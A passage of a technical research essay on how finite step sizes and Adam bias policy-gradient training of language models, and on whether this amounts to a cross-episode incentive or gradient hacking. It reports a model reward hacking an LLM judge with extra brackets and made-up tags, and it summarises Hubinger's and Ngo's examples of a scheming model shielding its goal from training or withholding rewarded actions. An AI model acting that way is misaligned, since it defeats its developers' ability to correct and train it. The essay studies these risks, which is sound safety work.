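For a policy, the effect is easier to estimate from how fast its behavior changes. In the earlier bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, if the log-odds $z$ of the better arm depends almost linearly on many parameters, the relative correction is $\tfrac12(1-2p)$ times the average change in $z$ per update. If 500 updates raise $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8, the correction has a magnitude of about 0.13 percent at either end and is zero at $p = 0.5$. If 10 updates produce the same change, it is about 6 percent at the ends. The language-model experiments described below ran for 270 to 1,500 updates, so a fraction of a percent seems a reasonable guess for a behavior that changes gradually over the whole run.

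That estimate ignores the curvature of the network. Two papers suggest that this may be acceptable for RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check scores each answer. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured the tangent kernel of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 samples. The kernel describes how a parameter change that affects one output affects the others, and it stays constant if outputs are linear in the parameters. RL changed it only slightly, much less than supervised fine-tuning did. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that RL also left the main singular directions of the weight matrices nearly unchanged, which fits its hypothesis that RL moves weights in low-curvature directions.

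But a constant kernel does not eliminate the whole correction. In the bandit with $b=J$, the frozen-data part came from the network's curvature and the distribution part came from the softmax. The kernel results are therefore evidence against a large frozen-data part, but they provide little evidence about the size of the distribution part.

Robot policies can behave differently because they often sample continuous actions from a normal distribution. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under some conditions, the curvature of PPO's loss on sampled actions grows as $1/\sigma^2$ as the policy's standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks. Reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 would raise the curvature a hundredfold, and a relative correction of 0.5 percent would become 50 percent.

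This result applies to individual stored actions, and the curvature of the expected reward need not grow. For example, if an action $a$ has reward $-a^2$ and the policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected reward is $-\mu^2-\sigma^2$, whose second derivative in $\mu$ is $-2$ for every $\sigma$. The steep curvatures of single actions cancel in the average, but they matter more when PPO makes several updates on the same actions.

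It would be better to measure the correction than to infer it. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* predicts the effect of each update $\Delta\theta$ on the objective as

$$g\cdot\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\mathsf T}\nabla^2J\,\Delta\theta .$$

For a plain step $\Delta\theta=hg$, the ratio of the second term to the first is $\tfrac h2\,g^{\mathsf T}\nabla^2J\,g/\|g\|^2$, which is the negative of the relative correction along the gradient. A training program that already computes both terms could therefore report this ratio at every step, at least within that paper's last-layer model.

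### Why Adam's learning rate is a poor guide

Ackermann and colleagues trained language models with learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$. Rates this small can still matter because they used Adam, which divides each component of the update by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of that component's squared gradient. When gradients are tiny, this division makes the step much larger.

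Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do We Need Adam?* that the standard deviation of $\sqrt v$ across parameters was $2.3\times10^{-7}$ during RL, about 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. If $\sqrt v$ itself were about that size, an Adam learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ would correspond to a plain SGD step size of about 13. This is only an illustration, since it combines numbers from different papers and treats a spread as a typical value, but it is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' remark that SGD needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW.

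With that larger learning rate, plain SGD worked surprisingly well. Averaged over six benchmarks with long replies, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 with SGD and 69.5 with AdamW, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.8 with SGD and 58.2 with AdamW. A test of the theory in a real language model can therefore use plain SGD, for which the theory is simplest.

Two other findings in the paper are relevant to how hard the correction would be to detect. The gradient in RL was almost perpendicular to the accumulated average of earlier gradients, with a cosine of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to a changing training landscape, but sampling noise alone could also produce it. SGD also left more than 99.8 percent of the weights unchanged to within $10^{-5}$, partly because rounding removes very small changes. Rounding could also remove a correction of a tenth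 of a percent.

### How Adam changes the implicit term

Adam also changes the correction itself. Ordinary momentum adds past gradients to the current one, with weights that decay by a factor $\beta$ per step, and this strengthens the gradient-norm penalty. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2024) cites a formula from earlier work that makes the penalty at $\beta=0.9$ 19 times as large as for plain gradient descent with the same effective step size.

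For full-batch Adam, they derive a different modified loss. When the gradient components are large compared with the small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\tilde L=L+\frac h2\left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}-\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\|\nabla L\|_1 ,$$

where $\rho$ sets how slowly $v$ forgets old gradients and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The common settings $\beta=0.9$ and $\rho=0.999$ give a coefficient of $-990h$. It is negative, so Adam's implicit term favors larger gradients. With $\rho=0.95$, which is common in language-model training, the coefficient is only $-10h$.

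The signs make sense when we consider how shrinking gradients affect the step. Momentum still contains older, larger gradients, so the step is larger than the current gradient alone would produce. The divisor also contains them, which makes the step smaller. When $\rho$ is closer to 1 than $\beta$ is, the divisor retains past gradients for longer, and its effect dominates. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of network, Cattaneo and colleagues found worse generalization where their theory predicted a stronger preference for large gradients.

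However, if the gradient components are small compared with the stabilizing constant, the sign flips and the theory again gives a penalty on the squared norm. That case may deserve more attention in RL because the gradients are so small. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) found in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* that with small, noisy batches, raising $\rho$ can counteract the preference for large gradients instead of strengthening it. Their calculation averages over shuffled passes through a fixed dataset, so it does not directly cover a policy that collects new samples for every update.

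With fresh samples, Adam has a bias that plain SGD lacks. In the bandit whose arms both give a reward of 1, with no baseline and $p=0.8$, plain SGD raises the log-odds by $0.2h$ in 80 percent of updates and lowers them by $0.8h$ in the rest, so the average change is zero. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient would move the log-odds by $h$ in the same directions, for an average increase of $0.6h$ in favor of the arm that is already more common.

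Adam lies between these two cases because its divisor includes the current gradient with a small weight. Without momentum and with $\rho=0.999$, an expansion around a steady $v$ gives an average push of about $0.00075h$. This push is small, but it is proportional to $h$ rather than $h^2$, so reducing the step size while keeping the total training time constant would not remove it. Anyone looking for the implicit regularizer in an Adam run could easily mistake this push for it.

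### Penalizing the gradient on purpose

Ackermann and colleagues provide the best evidence that gradient size matters in language-model RL. They were trying to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. They argue that flawed rewards often have narrow peaks, where a slight change in the reply changes the score a lot. A penalty on the gradient norm favors flatter regions of parameter space, and a policy in a flat region should be less likely to sit on such a peak.

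To connect flatness with accuracy, they consider pairs of similar actions, at most a distance $\delta$ apart. Suppose the true reward can differ by at most $L\delta$ within such a pair, but the learned reward differs by more than $K$, which is larger. The learned reward must then be wrong about how strongly people would prefer one action to the other. If such pairs make up a fraction $P$ of the policy's samples, the excess loss in predicting preferences is at least

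$$2\big[\text{sigmoid}(K)-\text{sigmoid}(L\delta)\big]^2P .$$

With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the bound is about 0.013.

The proof that flatness limits the number of such pairs assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution of fixed width. Language models choose discrete tokens, and their distributions can narrow. A softmax policy also has small gradients when it is nearly deterministic, a case the proof excludes by fixing the width. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a flawed reward may have flat peaks, in which case the penalty could encourage reward hacking. A stock reply that reliably fools a judge would be an example.

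Their first experiments relied on the implicit term. The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. In these experiments, the current policy replaced the reference model every 200 updates, a step called a reference reset. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, with a strong reward model standing in for human judgment. The gradient norm jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had leveled off, as did the sensitivity to random parameter changes and the reward model's error. Resets raised the share of summaries preferred to a reference summary from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5 and 82.0 percent).

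Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resets to the implicit regularization of SGD. They show that a weaker KL penalty, or one that weakens over time, does not match the resets, even though all three have the same optimum in theory. This rules out one rival explanation but doesn't establish theirs. Gradients shrink in almost any run that converges, and the experiment did not compare step sizes. The optimizer was also Adam with $\beta=0.9$ and $\rho=0.999$, for which the full-batch theory usually predicts the opposite preference.

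Explicit gradient regularization gave clearer results. To compute the penalty's gradient, they used a method that Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, had studied on image classifiers. It computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ times that gradient in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient again, and uses

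$$\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon\nabla L)-\nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon}\approx\nabla^2L\,\nabla L .$$

The training step then includes this vector multiplied by a strength $\gamma$. The penalty added little to the total time per update. In one experiment, generating the replies took 7.4 seconds per update, while computing the update took 0.06 seconds without the penalty and 0.15 seconds with it.

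The table gives the share of replies preferred to a reference on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and test accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The GSM8K reward came from either a fixed rule or a language model judge. All models are from the Qwen 2.5 family.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
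| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The largest difference came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a judge. Training without the penalty reduced the model's accuracy from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. In the same setup, the half-billion-parameter model learned to confuse the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up tags, and its gradient norm rose as the hacking began. With a fixed rule instead of a judge, there was less to exploit and the gains were smaller.

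The penalty also changed which questions the model learned to answer. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.3 percent to 54.8 percent without the penalty and to 57.6 percent with it. Between updates 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent without the penalty and rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent with it.

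Most of these comparisons are fairly small, and the larger GSM8K models were run only once each. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, but reference resets did slightly better in the run with the most accurate reward model.

It is uncertain how these penalties compare in strength with the implicit one. As implemented in the published pseudocode, the penalty with $\gamma=0.001$, the value used for the math tasks, matches the implicit penalty of plain SGD with a step size of 0.002. But Adam rescales every component, and its implicit term usually has the opposite sign, so $\gamma$ and the learning rate are not enough to determine which influence was stronger in these runs.

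### What the penalty leaves out

The penalty used by Ackermann and colleagues differs from the term at issue here in a more basic way. They computed both gradients on the same replies, although the perturbed model would have written somewhat different ones, so their main experiments omit the distribution part. The penalty could favor parameters at which the sampled replies produced smaller gradients, but it didn't account for how changing the parameters would change which replies were sampled.

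In the stock-reply tie, this omission can reverse the direction of the penalty. Suppose attempts always have even odds of success, the baseline is 0.5, and a penalty of $\tfrac\gamma2$ times the squared update applies to one reply at a time. Let $p$ be the probability of an attempt. With the reply held fixed, making attempts more likely shrinks an attempt's score, so the penalty pushes the log-odds of attempting up at the rate $0.25\gamma p^2(1-p)^2$. If the penalty also accounts for how often the model attempts, the rate becomes

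$$-0.125\,\gamma\,p(1-p)^2(1-3p).$$

At $p=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the push is +0.00064 in the first version and −0.00064 in the second.

In an appendix, Ackermann and colleagues tried to include the missing part, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the summarization task. One version weighted the old replies by the ratio of their probabilities under the two sets of parameters. In another, the perturbed model wrote new replies. The table shows the share of summaries preferred to the reference.

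| Replies for the second gradient | $\gamma=0.0003$ | $\gamma=0.001$ | $\gamma=0.003$ | $\gamma=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old replies | 48.7% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 47.6% |
| Old replies, reweighted | 52.2% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 42.9% |
| New replies | 53.0% | 49.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

Old replies did best at three of the four strengths. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the variance that new replies add. The formula supports this explanation for strong penalties, because it divides the difference between two noisy gradients by $\varepsilon=0.001$. At $\gamma=0.01$, independent noise in the two gradients makes the combined update about 13 times as noisy as an ordinary one. But at $\gamma=0.001$ the first gradient cancels, leaving only the gradient at the perturbed parameters, which is no noisier than usual, and old replies still led by 9 points. Each cell is a single run, and the top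 row changes by almost 10 points between neighboring strengths, so much of the pattern could be chance.

They also argue that the two sets of parameters are close enough to skip the correction, since the probability ratios had a standard deviation of only about 0.25. That may be good enough for training, but it doesn't make the distribution part negligible, because the penalty depends on the small difference between the two gradients, and the shift in probabilities contributes directly to that difference.

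This appendix is the closest thing to a published test of the distribution part. But it measures whether including that part improves summaries, not whether it changes how often the model produces replies it learns little from.

### Alternating good and bad replies

Shigida and Yu worked out the alignment term for updates that alternate between reinforcing good replies and suppressing bad ones. For $B$ small steps in random order, the extra second-order term is

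$$\frac{1}{4B}\nabla\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla L^-\cdot\nabla L^+\big],$$

where $L^+$ is the loss for good replies and $L^-$ the loss for bad ones. It favors parameters at which learning the good replies and unlearning the bad ones move the model in the same direction. They hoped this would counter a known problem in preference training, where suppressing a bad reply also suppresses a similar good one.

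In their formula, the coefficient of the ordinary gradient-norm contribution is $B-2$ times that of the new term. For $B=32$, which they take as a realistic upper limit, it is 30 times as large. Ackermann and colleagues used batches of 256 and 1,024, where the new term would be even weaker by comparison.

Their fixed-data experiment trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K problems. As predicted, the inner product of the two gradients fell more slowly in the alternating run than in the combined run. But the alternating run used half the combined run's learning rate, instead of the roughly 71 percent required by their analysis, and smaller steps would slow almost any change. The result is at most a preliminary sign that alternation helps on fixed data.

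### A test that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the implicit term when a policy trains on its own data. The experiments above vary explicit penalties, optimizers or the order of updates, usually on tasks where one behavior receives more reward than another. A decisive test would need to compare behaviors that receive equal reward but produce updates of different sizes, with several controls.

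The simplest test uses the tie between a stock reply and an attempt, with a coin flip deciding whether the attempt succeeds, so training cannot raise the success rate. Exact updates do not change this policy, so any consistent drift must come from sampling noise, reused data or the optimizer.

A harder version lets attempts improve while preserving the tie. Before each update, the experimenter measures the current success rate on separate samples and sets the stock reply's reward equal to it. Attempting then never has a higher expected reward than the stock reply, although the model learns only from attempts. If separate parameters control the choice and the quality of attempts, the average update to the choice is zero, and so is its finite-step correction. As in the two-prompt example, this update field is not the gradient of any objective. A real preference for small updates would still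 lower the log-odds of attempting, at a rate of 0.00039 when $h=0.1$ and both probabilities are one half. This version can therefore distinguish such a preference from the lag in ordinary policy-gradient training.

| Explanation | Average drift with the tie held | Half the step size, twice the steps | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite steps only lag behind gradient flow | None | None | None |
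| SGD prefers a small average update | Toward the stock reply | Half the drift | Same drift |
| Noise makes runs linger | None, but runs spread out | Half the variance | Less variance |
| Training reuses sampled replies | Depends on the use of probability ratios | Half the drift | Less drift |

The step-size comparison has to keep total training time (step size times number of steps) constant, because otherwise the run with larger steps trains for longer. An effect that stays the same when the step size halves does not come from finite steps, and could be an ordinary side effect of shared parameters or a bias from Adam.

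Another check is to change the baseline, which should leave the average update from fresh samples unchanged but alter the noise, and therefore how long runs spend near each extreme. If the training program computes the baseline from each group of replies, changing the group size also slightly changes the effective step size, so the experimenter should correct for that.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the changing distribution by making one update and then computing the next separately from four kinds of data: new replies from the updated policy, new replies from the old policy, those same old-policy replies with importance weights, and the exact replies used for the first update. Comparing new replies from the two policies shows the effect of the changed distribution. Comparing new replies from the old policy with the reused replies shows the effect of repeating the same noise.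 In their appendix, Ackermann and colleagues compared old and new replies in a way that changed both the distribution and the noise.

The bandit with unequal rewards can test whether an experiment is sensitive enough to measure unknown differences, because the difference there is known. After an exact first update at $p=0.2$ and $h=0.1$ with no baseline, the average gradient should be 0.1615 on the new policy's data and 0.1595 on the old policy's. Importance weights should bring the second figure back to 0.1615.

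Noise is the main obstacle. In the held tie, a preference of the predicted size would move the log-odds by 0.000039 per update, while the random movement from a single reply has a standard deviation of about 0.018. The average drift would equal its standard error after roughly 200,000 single-reply updates, or 800 updates with 256 replies each. Reaching three standard errors would take about 7,200 of the 256-reply updates, each starting from the same parameters, which is quite feasible for a small model.

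The first experiments should use plain SGD without momentum or gradient clipping, and store the weights at high precision. Clipping limits the length of an update, which breaks the link between gradient size and step length that these experiments would test. PPO is also harder to test because its limit on probability ratios can abruptly switch off an action's gradient, while the expansion assumes a smooth update field, as Smith and colleagues point out.

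If the small test finds an effect, a method from Beukman and colleagues could help extend the test to PPO. They use one policy to collect data and another, whose parameters are a running average of recent ones, to limit how far the new policy can move. This lets them change the size of the policy step without changing how much data they collect each round. A test on PPO would have to vary that step size and the inner learning rate separately.

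### Making the effect smaller

Smaller steps shrink every finite-step term but require more updates. Larger batches reduce the effects of noise and reused replies but leave the lag of the exact gradient unchanged. Collecting new replies for every update removes the drift from reuse, and a baseline close to the expected reward removes the noise from replies that earn exactly that amount. If developers care which of several equally rewarded behaviors the policy learns, it may be easiest to make the rewards differ, since even a slight difference can outweigh the lingering caused by noise.

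A midpoint method can also cancel the leading correction directly. An ordinary update uses a gradient that is on average half a step out of date. The midpoint method instead takes a trial step of $\tfrac h2g$, collects data with the resulting policy, and computes a new gradient there. It then uses that gradient to take the full step from the original parameters. With exact gradients, this agrees with gradient flow through order $h^2$. Each update requires two rounds of data collection, because reusing the replies from the first round would leave the distribution part of the correction in place.

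## Is this a cross-episode incentive or a weak form of gradient hacking?

A cross-episode incentive is a training pressure toward behavior in one episode because of its effect on later episodes. In gradient hacking, a model deliberately acts to influence how training changes it. A policy with a single parameter could be under a cross-episode incentive, but it couldn't hack its gradients, because one number can't represent that the policy is being trained.

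The finite-step correction in plain SGD is neither a cross-episode incentive nor a weak form of gradient hacking. The best argument for calling it an incentive is that even a very small effect could decide between behaviors that earn equal reward.

### Which later effects count

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the incentivized episode is the span of time over which an action's consequences can influence the gradients. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the episode can last at most six months and may be much shorter.

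Training can still indirectly produce goals that extend beyond the episode. In an example from Carlsmith, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, and the model learns the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. Coins collected after ten minutes never affected a gradient, so a model whose goal excluded them could have earned the same reward.

Developers can also pick too short a unit, such as by treating each token that a language model predicts as a separate episode. Carlsmith points out that ordinary transformer training also encourages computation that helps with later tokens, so the incentivized episode is longer than one token.

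His definition depends on whether the gradients are causally sensitive to an action's later consequences. But an action can affect a later gradient, for instance by making it noisier, without becoming more or less likely as a result. A stricter test is whether the later effect changes how strongly training reinforces or discourages that action on average.

### What gradient hacking requires

Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, used the term for a model that searches for ways to achieve its own goal while pretending to share the developers' goal. Such a model might deliberately act so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way. In one of his examples, the model checks whether its goal is still intact and fails badly at the task if it isn't. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent leaves the goal unchanged.

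*Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (Ngo, 2022) gives a broader definition. The model must have information about the possible courses of training that the training algorithm doesn't use when choosing updates, and it must use that information to influence its training, at least in the medium term.

In several of Ngo's reinforcement learning examples, a policy influences its training through the choice of data. It might avoid actions it knows would earn more reward, so that training never reinforces them. It might deliberately provoke mistaken feedback from humans. If it knows which of its actions earned the reward, it might take them earlier or later in the episode, which changes how much credit they receive. Ngo expects this to be easier with simple algorithms like REINFORCE. He later adopted "credit hacking" as the general term and kept "gradient hacking" for tricks that exploit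 gradient descent itself, but all these cases involve a model that uses what it knows about training.

The finite-step correction meets neither condition. It appears in a bandit whose policy is one number, and it comes from the optimizer, whose step size alters the model's decisions. Gradient hacking works in the opposite direction, with the model's decisions altering the course of training.

If anything, finite steps make Hubinger's example harder to carry out. His model protects its goal with a steep rise in the loss around the current parameters. Plain gradient descent with step size $h$ can't settle in a minimum with curvature above $2/h$, so at $h=0.1$ the parameters would bounce out of any minimum with curvature above 20. Starting the steep rise some distance from the current parameters would avoid this problem, but the goal could then drift until the parameters reached the rise.

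### The argument for an incentive

A model's behavior determines the data it trains on, and that data determines later updates. If training also adjusts the parameters according to this effect, it favors behaviors for how they change later training.

A model's behavior determines its training data, both in on-policy reinforcement learning and when the model trains on its own text. That data also affects later updates, though if the model trains on everything it writes, the data only adds noise to them.

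The argument fails at the claim that training moves the parameters according to this effect. In the stock-reply tie, the correction only described how far finite updates lag behind gradient flow, although it seemed to push against attempting because attempts led to learning. The same is true of training on text that passes a fixed filter, where the objective is the pass rate.

When the model writes only the prompts and someone else supplies the answers, the claim has even less support, because no update directly reinforces the choice of a prompt.

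A more general objection is that the modified objective $J-\frac h4\|\nabla J\|^2$ contains only the current episode's expected reward and its gradient, so it can't favor giving up reward now for more reward later. The gradient norm does indicate how large the next update will be, so there could still be an incentive concerning the updates themselves.

### An action that pays off in the next episode

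Suppose an agent can invest, which lowers its reward in the current episode by 0.1 and adds 1 to every reward in the next episode. An agent that always invests earns 0.9 per episode after the first, and one that never invests earns nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of investing, with its log-odds as the only parameter. The table gives the possible updates at $p=0.5$ without a baseline, in units of $h$.

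| Previous episode | Update if the agent invests | Update if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | +0.45 | −0.50 | −0.025 |
| Didn't invest | −0.05 | 0 | −0.025 |

An earlier investment makes the current updates much larger but doesn't change their average. As with Carlsmith's generous agent, the bonus arrives whatever the agent does now, so it cancels out of the average update. That average is $-0.1p(1-p)$ with or without the earlier investment, and it would be the same if the bonus were 1,000. Because it is negative, training teaches the agent to stop investing.

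The finite-step correction doesn't help. If $c$ is the bonus carried over from the previous episode, the current objective is $J=c-0.1p$, and $c$ drops out of both $\nabla J$ and the penalty on its norm. At $p=0.8$ and $h=0.1$, the correction slows the decline in investing by about 0.05 percent, with or without a bonus.

Larger steps don't change this. Whatever happened earlier, the bonus multiplied by the current score averages to zero, so on average it adds nothing to any single update. The bonus depends on the parameters that sampled the previous action, but the policy gradient differentiates only the probabilities of current actions. If the trainer also credited each action with the next episode's reward, the average gradient at $p=0.5$ would be +0.225 instead of −0.025.

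In a footnote to *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith says he still has a doubt about his example of an agent that can either take 1 point or give 10 to the next day's agent. Days that follow a gift will go better than expected, so if updates depend on how far the reward exceeds expectations, training might reinforce the generous policy that led to those days.

With plain policy gradients, it doesn't, because a good day reinforces whichever action the agent takes that day. If the agent gives half the time, the expected reward is 5.5. On a day after a gift, giving raises the log-odds of giving by $2.25h$ and refusing lowers them by $2.75h$, so the average change is still $-0.25h$.

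The result would be different if the earlier investment paid off only when the agent invested again. The average push toward investing would then be $p(1-p)(p-0.1)$, which is positive whenever the agent invests more than 10 percent of the time. Investing could then become more frequent even with vanishingly small steps. But each update would credit the current investment only with what it earned in the current episode, so this would not be a cross-episode incentive either.

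### Algorithms that do favor later benefits

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" when a behavior would improve performance, and "hidden" when the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there. In the investment example, the incentive to invest is present but hidden under policy gradient training. They designed small tests to find which changes to a training algorithm reveal such incentives.

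In one supervised learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the random variation in the other at the next step. A prediction of just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, so it reduces the total error over the two steps if the variance it removes is larger than that. Plain SGD passed the test by keeping its predictions low, just as REINFORCE passed the prisoner's dilemma test by learning to defect.

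Adding population-based training changed the results. This method regularly replaced the worst 20 percent of learners with copies of the best 20 percent, then randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, learners often gave up immediate performance for later gains. Shorter intervals between comparisons made this more common.

Cooperation can emerge partly because the algorithm compares learners after they have benefited from their earlier actions. But it emerged even when the algorithm compared learners after every step. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one begins to defect, it earns half a point, and the algorithm copies it over another learner. The copy also earns half a point at first, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector now loses half a point because it defected on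 the previous step. If we follow the copying rule for a few more rounds, both defectors fall behind and cooperators replace them.

They suggest that two mechanisms are at work: selection over a longer period, and a correlation between a learner's policy and its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on its last move, so it tends to be in a better position. To separate the two mechanisms, they used REINFORCE as the outer algorithm, with the total reward over an interval as its objective. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

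Q-learning tested correlation alone. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would be −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. But in the runs that learned to cooperate, Q-learning estimated both averages at about −0.07. Given the game's rewards, this means that about 93 percent of cooperative moves followed another cooperative move, compared with about 43 percent of defections.

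Agents learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, and cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But each agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and the game began as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect.

Plain policy gradients can make the same mistake if consecutive episodes share random draws. Suppose the agent in the investment example invests whenever a random number is below $p$, and the next episode uses the same number. As long as $p$ barely changes, the agent repeats its choice, so it receives the bonus exactly when it invests again. Investing then appears to earn 0.9 and not investing appears to earn 0, so the average push at $p=0.5$ is +0.225, the same as from deliberately counting the next episode's reward. Repeated sampling seeds, which caused rapid collapse in Liu and Han's self-training experiments,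 could therefore create a real cross-episode incentive if actions affect later episodes.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, called context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so when one learner improves its environment, another benefits. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the plain algorithms in most tests with population-based training, although ten learners compared at every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It also prevented Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time.

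Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles and affected whether the user came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent. Swapping had little effect on it, possibly because the user populations diverged and each came to need a different recommender.

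These experiments show how strong an influence usually has to be to reward benefits in later episodes. Carlsmith notes that a selection process outside the training loop may be much weaker than gradient descent within it. For example, researchers select among learners by keeping the algorithms that work best, but he considers that pressure small enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming.

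### Can a behavior win by lasting longer?

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) discusses how to train a question-answering system without giving it an incentive to manipulate the answers used to grade it. In the comments, Ofer described an algorithm that rewards later benefits without calculating them. After each episode, the algorithm replaces the model's parameters with random ones if the model failed and leaves them unchanged if it succeeded. It should eventually arrive at a model that succeeds in every future episode, if one exists.

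The algorithm uses only the current episode, but it selects for models that last. A model that fails in 1 percent of episodes lasts 100 episodes on average, and one that fails in 10 percent lasts ten. If random draws produce both equally often, the algorithm spends about 91 percent of its time with the more reliable model. A model that helps its future self succeed also lasts longer, so the algorithm selects for that too.

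Dai replied that gradient descent seems different, because the gradient for a single episode should lead away from parameters that reduce future losses by increasing the current loss. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument as it applied to gradient descent, though he thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

Hubinger thought long-range goals might arise anyway, because they could be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai objected that if some parameters control how far ahead a model plans, gradient descent should keep adjusting them until the model considers only the current episode. Hubinger answered that the boundary between episodes is artificial. An agent that learns to plan within an episode might naturally continue planning past the end, especially in the real world, where its actions have lasting effects.

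Paul Christiano, another participant, suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce policies with a given property. Ofer's algorithm clearly favors policies that earn high rewards in later episodes, but Christiano saw no obvious way for ordinary reinforcement learning to do so. He added that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing each episode's reward.

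These replies apply only to behavior that lowers reward in the current episode. If two behaviors earn the same reward in that episode, the current gradient doesn't favor either, and convergence to the best reward doesn't determine which one the policy learns. A small effect could then determine the outcome, which is the strongest reason to take the implicit terms seriously. Nearly deterministic policies seem to add to the concern because they rarely produce data that would change them.

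To examine the tie, make the investment free. Call it a gift that adds 1 to the next episode's reward, and let $p$ be the probability of giving. The game used by Krueger and colleagues has a similar setting, in which cooperating has no immediate cost. Since the current expected reward doesn't depend on $p$, its gradient and the finite-step correction are both zero. Noise remains, and its variance is

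$$D=p(1-p)\big[p(1-b)^2+(1-p)b^2\big],$$

where $b$ is the baseline. Runs stay longest where $D$ is small.

| Baseline | $D$ at $p=0.01$ | $D$ at $p=0.99$ | Where runs stay longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000099 | 0.0098 | Where they rarely give |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Equally long at both ends |
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.000099 | Where they almost always give |

A gift is worth the same to the next episode in every row, yet changing the baseline from 0 to 1 reverses which behavior lasts longer. So the noise does not favor gifts because of their later benefits. If the baseline equaled each episode's actual bonus, $D$ would be zero and the policy would never move. Krueger and colleagues' rewards correspond to the middle row when the trainer uses no baseline. With small steps, some runs would therefore drift toward nearly constant cooperation by chance, which would not be evidence of an incentive.

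The noise resembles Ofer's algorithm in that parameters with small random updates tend to last. But his algorithm removes models that fail, whereas SGD can leave a failing policy unchanged if its reward matches the baseline. How long a policy lasts under SGD is therefore only loosely connected to how well it performs, now or later.

The long plateaus where the policy is nearly deterministic don't require an implicit regularizer either, since they already occur under gradient flow. Committal behavior can make them more common, but it comes from sampling, not from the gradient-norm term.

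### Selection without intention

Whether lasting longer counts as selection depends on the definition. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from the principle that AI systems will tend to have cognitive patterns whose behavior gets those patterns selected. To estimate how strongly training selects for a pattern, one works out which actions the pattern would produce and how much those actions would contribute to its influence in the deployed model.

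On this account, a habit that survives because it produces few changes is selected to some extent, since it is more likely to be there when training ends. By Carlsmith's standard, it is not under direct pressure, because no gradient favors it for surviving. Both descriptions can be correct, and neither implies that the trained model wants to survive. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, also cautions that the behavioral selection model leaves out many of the more concrete ways motivations can arise.

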